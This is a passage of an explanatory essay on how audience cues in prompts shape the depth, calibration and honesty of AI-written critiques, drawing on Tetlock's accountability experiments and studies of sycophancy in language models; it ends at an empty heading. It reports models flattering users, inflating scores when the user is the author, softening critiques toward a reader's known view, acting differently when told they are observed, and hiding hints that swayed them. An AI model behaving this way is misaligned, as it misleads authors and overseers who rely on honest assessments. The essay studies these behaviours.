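# How the Imagined Audience Shapes the Rigor of AI-Generated Critique

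## The parties to a critique and the three measures of rigor

People ask language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to criticise written work. Researchers paste in drafts of papers, students paste in essays, and AI companies have one model mark the answers of another. Many of these requests mention what sort of critic the model should be, who wrote the work, who will read the critique or what will follow from it. Any such remark is an *audience cue*, and it can change the critique even when the work stays the same. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who tend to think more self-critically when they must justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know, and to drift towards that person's views when they do know them. It is hard to say whether language models do the same without first distinguishing the different people involved in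 a critique and the different qualities that make it rigorous.

Take an imaginary abstract:

> We studied whether ten minutes of guided breathing before an exam improves results. In a first-year course, 42 students volunteered for the breathing session and 180 did not. The volunteers scored 6 points higher on average. We conclude that guided breathing raises exam performance, and we recommend it to all universities.

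The central flaw is that the students chose their own group. Those who sign up for an extra session before an exam may be more diligent than those who don't, and might have scored higher anyway. Lesser faults include the sweeping advice drawn from a single course.

Four users paste this abstract into the same model and write "Please criticise this." The first adds nothing, the second adds "I wrote this", the third adds "You are a strict reviewer", and the fourth adds "A committee will read your report."

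### Critic, author, reader and consequences

"You are a strict reviewer" describes the *critic*, who writes the critique. "I wrote this" identifies the *author*, whose work the critic is judging. The committee is the *reader*, who will read or judge the critique. A user can also mention *consequences*, such as the committee rejecting any paper with a score below 5. We list consequences separately because they can matter even when the people stay the same. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that model judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned what their verdicts would lead to.

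Ordinary prompts mix these cues. "I wrote this" identifies the user as the author, which also makes the author the reader of the reply. The user's personal stake seems to have its own effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models gave in to a mistaken opinion considerably more often when the prompt put it in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("They believe").

The blogger Sean Goedecke applies this in *When you should lie to the language model*, which recommends telling the model that someone else wrote the text. Before doing so, Goedecke got praise followed by a few objections; afterwards, the whole reply was detailed criticism. This is one person's experience, and the suggested prompt changes more than the stated author, because it also gives the model permission to be as critical as needed. Goedecke also observes that a model will treat pasted text as the user's own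 unless told otherwise. If so, the bare request in the example already carries an author cue, and "no context" is a less neutral experimental condition than it looks.

The phrase "reviewer identity" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the role the model plays as a reviewer or the person who will review what the model writes. The word "persona" has a similar ambiguity in research on language models. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two lines of work that use the word, one on roles that users assign to a model and one on adapting a model to the person it serves.

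Accountability research concerns the person who receives a judgment. In an experiment reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), some participants expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant, whose politics they either knew or did not know. They were not asked to play a role. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability down into the question "Who must answer to whom for what", under which rules and with which consequences. In a critique, the critic answers to the reader for a judgment of the author's work. To test accountability, an experimenter therefore has to change who will read the critique. Having a model play a strict reviewer does not test it, however severe the resulting critique.

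A model never meets the committee and only receives a sentence that mentions one, but such a sentence can still affect its behaviour. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models behaved differently when a prompt described an observer, and leaves open whether they are aware of being observed.

### How a prompt changes what a model writes

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of documents to predict how a text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that good prediction requires some model of the people in those documents, including their goals and writing style. The prediction then depends on the prompt. If the prompt opens like a referee's report that recommends rejection, a list of faults is likely to follow, whereas encouragement is more likely if it opens with someone thanking a friend for sharing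 a draft.

After this first stage, developers adjust the model so that it answers as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues think of the assistant as one character that the model has learned to portray, though they are unsure how completely this describes it. An *assigned role*, or persona, is an identity that the user gives the model in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, define it as a role that describes how the user expects the model to behave. If Marks and colleagues are right, the prompt "you are a strict reviewer" should make the model more likely to write what strict reviewers write. The prompt gives the model no new facts about breathing exercises or statistics.

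Much of the later adjustment consists of *preference training*, which moves a model towards answers that raters prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual procedure. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward r, a number for each answer, so that the gap between two rewards predicts the raters' choice. In the most widely used version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

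1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The developers then train the model to produce answers with a high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly the training favors high reward.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model praises weak abstracts half the time and criticises them the other half, and raters choose the praise in 60% of comparisons. With β at 1, the trained model praises 60% of the time. With β at 5, it praises 88% of the time. The result also depends on how the model behaved before training. If it had praised weak abstracts only 1% of the time, training with β at 5 would raise that to about 7%. In their experiments,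 Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and that the models' behaviour shifted accordingly.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Researchers disagree about what it includes. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Forty-four of the papers dealt with models that openly gave in to a user's error, and only five with models that put the user's comfort first, for example by avoiding unwelcome feedback. The experts mostly recognised flattery as sycophantic but were divided over softened feedback. This gap is a problem for critique because an author who knows to discount compliments still can't take account of an objection the critic left out.

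The problem persists in recent models, but in a different form. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices and found that many newer ones agree less when a user seeks agreement with "right?". But when users said they had settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

A *model judge* is a language model that scores or ranks work, including other models' answers. It is closely related to the reward model used in preference training, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Model judges act as critics, and an audience cue may shift their verdicts. Researchers also use them to grade critiques, where a judge that favors long or scholarly-sounding answers can make a poor critique look good.

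### Depth, calibration and honesty

*Depth* is how well a critique identifies the important flaws and supports each point with evidence and reasons. *Calibration* is how well the critic's scores match the quality of the work, and how well its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. *Honesty* is whether the model gives the same assessment it would give without the audience cue, and whether it discloses what influenced that assessment.

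A reviewer can be stronger on one half of depth and weaker on the other. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and machine reviews of more than 11,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On average, human reviewers aimed 45% of their criticisms at a paper's ideas, framing or limitations rather than its facts and procedures. For the language model Gemma 3, the figure was 38%, but it more often explained the reasoning behind a complaint. Gemma 3 therefore argued its points more fully but chose them somewhat less well. The labelling was also done by a language model, which agreed only moderately with human labels, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact size.

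Researchers can check the choice of target more directly by planting errors in a paper. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 pairs, each consisting of a paper and an inserted error that undermines one of its key claims. GPT-5, the best model at the time, identified 39.1% of the errors when it could propose ten candidate passages. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. Models caught the first set too easily, so the researchers had to delete text as well as alter it to make the errors hard enough. This makes sense, because a missing safeguard leaves no false sentence to point at. The breathing abstract has a similar omission, since it doesn't compare the two groups' earlier marks. However, the psychology benchmark does not count false alarms, so a critic that objected to everything would do very well.

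A critique can have depth but fail the other two measures. For example, a model that reads "I wrote this" might explain that the volunteers may have been stronger students from the start, note that their earlier marks are missing, and still give the abstract 9 out of 10, when it would give the same abstract 3 without that cue. The objection is correct and well reasoned, but the score does not fit the work, and the critique does not mention what raised it.

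Establishing calibration takes more than one critique. If a critic calls many of its claims 80% certain, about 80% of them should be correct. A critic can be well calibrated without being deep or honest. Suppose one scores a hundred abstracts without giving reasons, and says each time that it judged the work purely on its merits. Its scores are close to those of a panel of experts, and its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right. But each prompt mentioned what the committee's chair thought of the abstract, and the critic followed the chair, who is an excellent judge. Without those remarks, its scores would have been quite different, so its claim to have judged purely on merit was false.

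The definition of honesty follows *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which first asked models neutral factual questions to establish what each one "believes", in the limited sense of what it consistently answers, and then pressured the same models to state something else. On this test, a model is lying if it contradicts its own neutral answer and merely inaccurate if that neutral answer is false. A critic can therefore be honest but useless. A model might call the breathing study well designed, give it 8 out of 10 with great confidence and complain only that the students' ages are missing. If it does so with or without "I wrote this" in the prompt, its critique is shallow and badly calibrated but still honest.

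Critiques are harder to assess than the facts in that benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted only explicit falsehoods and left out matters of opinion, whereas a critic can mislead by dropping an objection. They also avoided prompts that offer new evidence, which may give a model good reason to change its answer. Audience cues need the same care. "I wrote this" has no bearing on whether volunteers differ from other students, but "the journal has already checked the earlier marks" plainly does. Whether a cue seems to make a critique less honest also depends on the baseline prompt. Parikh's 106 models, given the same "right?", seemed on average to resist it by about 1, 7 or 17 points, depending on how the experimenter had worded the neutral question and its matching tag.

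Honesty also requires disclosure. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers in which models followed a misleading hint, and sorts them by whether the model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning, in its answer, in both or in neither. If a committee sees only the answer, the model needs to acknowledge the hint there.

In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks them to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", so they can be tactful as long as they stay honest. Anthropic also does not count playing a role as lying if the user asks for it and both sides know that the words are not the model's own view. A hostile review is therefore not a lie to the user who requested it. But if the user passes the review on to the committee without mentioning the role, the committee does not know that the model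 was playing one.

### Length, tone and vocabulary

A reader who has not studied the work can hardly see any of these qualities and may be tempted to judge by appearances. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which people rated either an original peer review or a version padded with useless text. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Although the padding covered nothing, raters gave the padded reviews higher marks on every criterion, above all for coverage.

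Studies of reviewing still commonly use length as a stand-in for substance, but *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) notes that length does not capture how much useful information a review holds. The seven-word question "Did the volunteers already have better marks?" addresses a central issue in the breathing study, which three pages on its formatting would not. Model judges used to favour long answers, as people do, but they may now do so less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges on one standard test, though it warns that other tasks may give different results.

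Harshness does not show rigor either. "This careless manuscript wastes the reader's time" identifies no flaw. A critic that gives every paper 2 out of 10 is as badly calibrated as one that gives every paper 9. If it scores that low only because the user asked for a strict reviewer, it also departs from the assessment it gives without that request. Politeness can mislead too. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists courteous wording among the things a model judge may mistake for quality.

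The same list includes references to research or to named experts, even irrelevant or fabricated ones. Technical vocabulary has a similar effect. "The design raises concerns about ecological validity and heteroskedasticity" (roughly, about whether the setting is realistic and whether the scores are equally spread out in both groups) would fit almost any study of students, and it doesn't address the claim about breathing. When Yang and colleagues prompted their model to attend to the concerns of expert reviewers, the formal elements of argument increased most, far more than the share of criticism aimed at a paper's ideas and limitations.

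## What accountability experiments found in people

The idea that people judge more carefully for some audiences than for others owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began testing it in the early 1980s. Accountability means expecting to have to explain and justify a judgment to someone, and earlier findings on its effects seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators defending a deal to their own side found it harder to compromise, and decision makers answering to a sceptical board put more money into failing policies. But in other studies, people who expected to justify a judgment paid more attention to the evidence. Tetlock proposed that the effect depends on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position.

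### The social contingency model

Tetlock called this theory the *social contingency model*. According to *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of the 1985 essay that set it out, the theory assumes that people want to keep the approval of those they answer to and, other things being equal, choose whatever takes the least effort. Tetlock and colleagues describe people as "cognitive misers", who like to make up their minds quickly and confidently.

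Suppose a lecturer has to discuss the breathing study tomorrow with a colleague they know is keen on breathing exercises. The easiest course is to form a favorable view of the study before they meet. Tetlock calls the shortcut behind this kind of *conformity* the *acceptability heuristic*. People adopt a position that their audience will obviously accept, which saves them the work of weighing the alternatives.

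The lecturer can't take that shortcut without knowing what the colleague thinks. The colleague might object that the volunteers chose their own group, or just as easily that the lecturer is dismissing a promising result. The lecturer therefore has a reason to think through both objections before taking a view. Tetlock calls this *pre-emptive self-criticism*.

But if the lecturer has already recommended the study to the whole department, changing sides would look weak, so the lecturer mostly looks for reasons the recommendation was right. The theory predicts this *defensive bolstering* whether or not the lecturer knows the colleague's views.

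These responses can also occur together. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess its opinion, move towards that guess and still prepare for objections. Under the theory, self-critical people consider more before they settle on an answer, but they may still be wrong.

### The first experiments

Tetlock published two relevant experiments in 1983. In one, as Psych Safety describes it, participants who expected to justify their opinions to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative moved their stated views towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the person's views kept their own positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways, apparently to anticipate counterarguments.

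In the second experiment, students read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the suspect was guilty. In such tasks, people often let whatever they read first dominate their verdict, which psychologists call a *primacy effect*. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, recall that accountability eliminated this effect and improved the students' memory of the evidence. According to Psych Safety, thinking improved only when students knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. This suggests that accountability changed how they read, because if it had only made them more careful about what they said, learning of it late should have worked too.

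Kruglanski and Freund's *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (1983) describes three experiments, with 200 school students and 144 trainee teachers, on how people settle on a judgment and stop noticing the alternatives. Tetlock and Mellers count it among the studies in which accountability made people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously.

### Thinking before and after taking a position

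The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues tested all three predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups of about 40. Everyone gave their thoughts and opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons.

A quarter of the participants were accountable to no one. The researchers promised them complete confidentiality and said that another institution would analyse the answers. The rest received the same promise about their written thoughts, but also learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some heard nothing about this partner's politics, some heard that the partner held consistently liberal views, and some heard that the partner held consistently conservative ones.

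The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating each policy on seven-point scales, such as from "foolish" to "wise". The other half rated the policies first. In both orders, the accountable participants knew about the conversation from the start.

To measure how people thought, two trained coders scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity*, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many distinct considerations a text recognises (*differentiation*) and how well it connects them (*integration*). Tetlock and colleagues give examples on capital punishment:

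- An answer that scored 1 called the death penalty barbaric, said that the nature of the crime made no difference and wondered why some people failed to see this.
- An answer that scored 3 set the feeling that some crimes deserve death beside the fear of executing an innocent person, and left the two unconnected.
- An answer that scored 5 explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently. It then supported the death penalty on condition that guilt was beyond doubt and the crime especially vicious.

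A 7 requires a text to work out complicated trade-offs between values or relationships between viewpoints. Nobody in the experiment scored 7.

The score measures a text's structure, regardless of which side the text takes, so it is a poor guide to a critique's depth. The sentence "The students chose their own group, so the comparison proves nothing" identifies the main flaw in the breathing study but would score about 1. A critic who praised the clear writing but regretted the small number of volunteers could score a 3 while missing that flaw.

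These were the average scores. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more liberal opinions.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Opinions, thoughts first | Opinions, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

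Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience showed the most complex thinking, as the theory predicts. The difference was statistically significant on three of the four issues and trended the same way on the fourth, tuition fees. People who knew their partner's politics shifted towards their partner's views, by 0.69 points for a liberal partner and 0.43 for a conservative one. Nervousness cannot explain this pattern, because accountable participants felt more nervous than the others regardless of what they knew about their partner.

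Among people who gave their ratings first, accountability lowered complexity. The average was 1.39 with an unknown audience and 1.64 with no audience. Expecting a conversation with an unknown partner therefore produced the most complex thinking when the ratings came second, and some of the simplest when they came first. A human reviewer who chooses a score before writing the report is in the less favourable position.

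Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they expected someone to question them. Those who gave their ratings first but expected no conversation scored 1.64, slightly above the 1.56 of those who wrote their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected commitment to simplify thought even in private, because people like to feel consistent. The evidence that expecting questions made a difference is weaker for the conservative audience, where the difference from no audience reaches the usual threshold of significance only on a one-sided test.

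### How large the gain was, and what moved people's opinions

An unknown audience raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05, which is still near the bottom of the scale. Coders give a 2 to a text that hints at a second consideration, for instance through a qualifier, without developing it. The average answer therefore went from mostly one-sided to hinting at another side. Few people in any group can have written the kind of conditional, connected argument that earns a 5.

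The same change in an average can come from quite different changes in individual answers. If every answer had scored either 1 or 3, the averages would mean that the share of two-sided answers rose from 28% without an audience to about 53% with an unknown one. The gain is also large compared with the differences between people. The test that Tetlock and colleagues report implies a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). An unknown audience thus had a strong effect, although scores stayed low throughout. The participants spent a few minutes jotting down thoughts, so the experiment cannot show how much an audience would add to a long and careful review.

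The participants' political mix also affected the scores. They wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often served to qualify a liberal argument. Perhaps for this reason, people who expected a conservative partner mixed liberal and conservative points about as much as those who expected an unknown partner, while people who expected a liberal partner did not. A reader known to disagree with the critic may therefore prompt more balance than one known to agree, even though both invite conformity.

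People shifted their opinions towards their partner's only when they had first written down their thoughts about the issues. Among those who gave their ratings straight away, the differences between audiences were small and not statistically significant. If conformity were an automatic shortcut, both groups should have shifted. Tetlock and colleagues infer that people who had time to prepare tried to see the issue as their partner did and came to share some of that view.

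The written thoughts support this reading. Participants with a liberal partner averaged 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for those with a conservative partner. They believed these notes were confidential, so they had less reason to tailor them. But adjusting for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts only reduced the audience's effect on stated opinions and did not eliminate it. Some people may simply have used the extra minutes to plan an agreeable conversation. In this experiment, asking people to think first did not protect them from conformity and may have contributed to it.

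### When accountability helps

Ten years later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces biases in judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. They found that it encourages self-critical thought under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate judgment rather than a particular conclusion, and is interested in how they reached it.

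If one of these conditions is missing, people usually have an easier way to satisfy their audience. They can agree with someone whose opinion they know, or bluff someone who knows little about the subject. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that an audience that rewarded humorous explanations would get humour, which does not improve accuracy.

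Tetlock thinks these conditions rarely hold. He told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people must respect the audience for it to help. His findings may also not apply to everyday settings. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a commentary on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, notes that Tetlock's participants had no personal interests at stake and no strong emotions about the outcome. Haidt doubts that people will think open-mindedly when they want or need to reach a particular conclusion. A reviewer judging a rival's or a friend's paper may be in that position.

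Where the conditions do hold, accountability can improve accuracy as well as complexity. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then asked the participants to predict other answers by the same people. According to Tetlock and Boettger, those who expected to justify their judgments predicted more accurately and were more realistic about how likely they were to be right. Their more complex thinking accounted for both improvements. This result bears more directly on calibration than the 1989 one, because opinions on capital punishment can't be checked against correct answers.

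Tetlock and Boettger noticed, however, that every experiment in which accountability had reduced bias used a task where people normally go wrong by considering too little. For example, they cling to a first impression or overlook a contradiction. In such tasks, almost anything that makes people consider more will help.

### The dilution effect

Tetlock and Boettger therefore chose a task in which people go wrong by considering too much. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some participants learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 31 or 3. Others also learned facts with no bearing on grades, for example that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, was cheerful and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Irrelevant facts like these tend to pull people's predictions towards the average, which psychologists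 call the *dilution effect*.

The researchers told everyone that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they should predict 3.0 if they found nothing useful. They then measured how far each prediction was from 3.0. Participants who were not accountable differed from the average by 0.58 points when they knew only Robert's study hours, and by 0.32 points when they also had the irrelevant facts. For participants who expected an interview about their judgments, the irrelevant facts reduced the difference from 0.62 to 0.11 points, which means they had almost stopped using the study hours, their one good piece of evidence.

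The participants' notes show how this happened. One accountable participant took the short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would harm Robert's grades. Another thought that cheerfulness suggested superficiality, and a third inferred from the tennis that Robert had plenty of energy and would do well. They were working hard to find meaning in irrelevant facts. Their notes also scored higher for integrative complexity, at 2.10 against 1.50 for unaccountable participants given the same facts. This gain was slightly larger than the one an unknown audience produced in the 1989 experiment, but here it accompanied worse judgment.

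A reluctance to make extreme predictions, which are harder to defend, cannot fully explain the effect of accountability. When participants knew only the study hours, the accountable ones were no more cautious than the others. When they also received relevant facts that pointed the same way, such as that a hard-working Robert found most courses very interesting, the accountable participants made more extreme predictions, 0.78 points from the average against 0.67 for the others. They used all the information they received, whether or not it was useful. Results were much the same in a second task, in which participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

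It is less certain that complex thinking caused the error. Among participants given irrelevant facts, the link between accountability and milder predictions weakened from a correlation of −0.36 to −0.21 when the researchers adjusted for complexity. This fits their explanation but leaves much of the effect unexplained. There is some evidence that using the irrelevant facts was a mistake, even though people reasonably expect a researcher to tell them things for a reason. The instructions warned participants that the information might not be useful, and before the experiment, at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each irrelevant fact as worthless for the prediction.

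A reviewer makes the equivalent error by treating every feature of a paper as a potential problem. Someone reviewing the breathing study who is anxious to seem thorough might question the length of the sessions, the choice of course and the wording of the title, as well as the decisive flaw, which is that the volunteers selected themselves. Each question could sound sensible, but together they would make that flaw look like one concern among several.

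Tetlock and Mellers describe another way accountability can change judgments without improving them. They imagine three equally skilled analysts who must decide from ambiguous evidence whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. One analyst raises the alarm on slight evidence because a missed case would be disastrous, and another waits for strong evidence because false alarms are costly. Pressure from above can change how much evidence an analyst needs before raising the alarm, but some evidence will remain ambiguous however strong the pressure.

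The same applies to critics. Suppose that flawed studies look, on average, one standard deviation more suspicious to a reviewer than sound ones, and that suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups. If the reviewer objects to every study that looks more suspicious than the average flawed one, they will catch 50% of flawed studies and wrongly object to 16% of sound ones. If they instead object to every study that looks more suspicious than the average sound one, they will catch 84% and wrongly object to 50%. The reviewer catches more flawed studies under the second policy but is no better at telling them from sound ones.

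### Later reviews and replications

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and found that accountability had many benefits for individual decisions and behaviour. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) focused on workplaces in *An accountability account* and found mixed results. They treat accountability as a state of mind, meaning that people respond to the questioning they expect, which may differ from what the formal rules provide for.

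A more recent experiment shows why that distinction matters. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) adapted Tetlock's murder trial for professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt organisation and estimated how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Half of the pieces suggested mismanagement. In the first two rounds, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators, the instructions told some participants that others would assess their judgments. This made no difference, and some participants turned out to have missed or disregarded that part of the instructions.

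In a third round, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers strengthened the accountability condition by telling participants to expect to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors. These participants remembered more of the arguments correctly and made fewer mistakes than the others, but their reasoning style did not differ significantly. The test of style was crude, since it mainly distinguished answers that listed unconnected points from those that weighed them against each other. Even so, the experiment supports the claim that accountability makes people more attentive, but not the claim that it makes their reasoning more complex.

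*The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance appraisal, tested a situation closer to a critic's by having 191 women rate an interviewer's performance. Half learned that a supervisor had already given the interviewer a negative rating. Those who knew this and were also accountable gave harsher and less accurate ratings, as the theory's account of conformity predicts. The theory also predicts that accountable raters who don't know the supervisor's opinion will think in more complex ways, but the thesis found no such gain.

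Experienced professionals conform too. For *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. These staff knew their clients and colleagues, whereas Tetlock had kept his participants from knowing who would question them.

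Accountability can also affect how people judge themselves, which matters when critic and author are the same person. In *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, Sedikides and Herbst (2002) examined why people describe themselves less flatteringly when they expect to defend the description to an audience. They found that expecting to be evaluated draws people's attention to their own weaknesses. This benefit applies to judgments people have not yet made. Someone who has already defended a piece of work in public has a position to protect, and the 1989 results suggest that an audience may then make them less self-critical.

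### Accountability for process and for outcome

Most of these experiments tested *process accountability*, in which people must explain how they reached a judgment. In practice, an employer or editor may care only whether the judgment was right, which is called *outcome accountability*. A reviewer who must explain why the volunteers' earlier marks matter is accountable for process, while one whose editor checks only whether past verdicts held up when others repeated the studies is accountable for outcome.

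Laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and abandon losing projects more readily. One explanation is that people who answer for results feel more stress and become rigid. Another is that a demand for the right answer gives them no guidance on how to find it. In one exception, outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that required people to judge many features as a whole, but impaired it on simple analytical tasks.

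Patil and colleagues also identify a serious weakness in these comparisons. Participants accountable for process usually did not know what the researchers regarded as a good procedure, while participants accountable for outcomes often knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical formula. The experiments therefore varied knowledge of the standard along with the type of accountability. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may come from uncertainty about the standard, which encourages self-criticism in Tetlock's theory.

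In an organisation with well-known rules for good procedure, the same demand might lead people to conform to those rules. For example, reviewers who know that the editor expects a comment on sample size can supply one whether or not the sample size matters. Tetlock and Mellers similarly warn that process accountability can decay into a ritual in which analysts put their effort into persuading superiors that they are rigorous.

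Small changes of wording may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast telling people they will be required to explain their conclusions with politely asking them to do so, and telling them to "justify/defend your views" with inviting them to help others understand those views. The first version in each pair sounds more like an order or an interrogation. Experimenters also often seemed to treat participants who were accountable for process with more respect, so some of the benefit could come from that respect too. Patil and colleagues note that the effects of these signals still need proper study.

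Chang and colleagues ran a much longer test, in which more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament spent ten months giving probabilities for world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for their accuracy, for following a set of forecasting guidelines, for both or for neither. Those accountable only for accuracy received the same guidelines but did not have to show that they had used them.

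Forecasters with any form of accountability beat those with none. Those held accountable for accuracy outperformed those held accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. Chang and colleagues had expected something like this, because people who must follow recommended practice are less free to experiment and learn from their results. The tournament gave forecasters up to 137 questions to learn from, whereas earlier experiments had usually lasted a single session. This does not establish which form is better in general. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that poor results from process accountability can always be blamed on the particular guidelines, and that clear, quick feedback may have favoured accountability for accuracy.

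Forecasters accountable for process, however, had to set out their reasoning in a form others could follow, and the knowledge they shared did more to improve other people's forecasts. Forecasters accountable for both process and outcome were more accurate than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge more effectively than those accountable for outcomes alone. An author who receives a critique is in a similar position to the people who used that shared knowledge. A score of 3 out of 10 may be accurate, but the author would learn only from the explanation that they should compare the students' earlier marks.

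## Critique for a reader whose views are known

In Tetlock's experiments, people who had time to think moved towards the views of a partner whose politics they knew. A user puts a model in a similar position by pasting in the breathing abstract and adding, "The professor who will read your critique is convinced that breathing exercises work." The professor's conviction doesn't change how the students ended up in their groups, so the critique should still lead with that flaw.

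In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. The feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This establishes only a change of tone, since a more positive reply may still list the same faults. All five assistants also date from 2023 or earlier.

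### How training could teach agreement

A model first learns to predict human writing, and people often write for someone whose opinion they know. Applicants describe a project in terms the funder favours, and a junior colleague who thinks the director's plan is weak will usually say so gently. When documents like these mention the reader's opinion, that opinion helps predict the text that follows. So a prompt that mentions the professor's conviction could make a gentle critique more likely, even if nobody has rewarded the model for pleasing anyone.

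Imitation could also lead towards disagreement, because strongly stated opinions on internet forums often draw attacks. The result would depend on which documents the prompt most resembles, and a request for feedback that a professor will read looks more like office correspondence than a forum argument.

There is little direct evidence for this step. Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through the stage in which developers train a model against a reward, and found that it was already sycophantic at the start. Some of the sycophancy must therefore have come from earlier training. But that training included both ordinary documents and example answers for the model to copy, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

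Preference training can then strengthen the habit. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the gap between the two rewards is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the model can either tell the professor that the study supports breathing exercises, with a few reservations (answer A), or explain that the study can't support them (answer B). Raters choose A in 55% of comparisons, so the gap is about 0.2. If the model wrote A and B equally often at first, strong training (β at 5) makes it write A 73% of the time.

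A model can write many versions of each answer. Shapira and colleagues show that when training is weak, whether it shifts the model towards agreement or correction depends on the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. A few lopsided comparisons can determine the sign of this average. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of writing B, the correcting answer, and raters prefer A to nine of them 55% of the time. The tenth explains the flaw so clearly that raters prefer it to A 95% of the time. The average is then about −0.11, so training favours criticism even though most of the critical answers lose to A. Raters' mild preference for agreement therefore does less harm if the model sometimes writes a very good correction.

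Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions on which the user had stated a mistaken position, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. When they chose from more answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest.

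### What raters prefer

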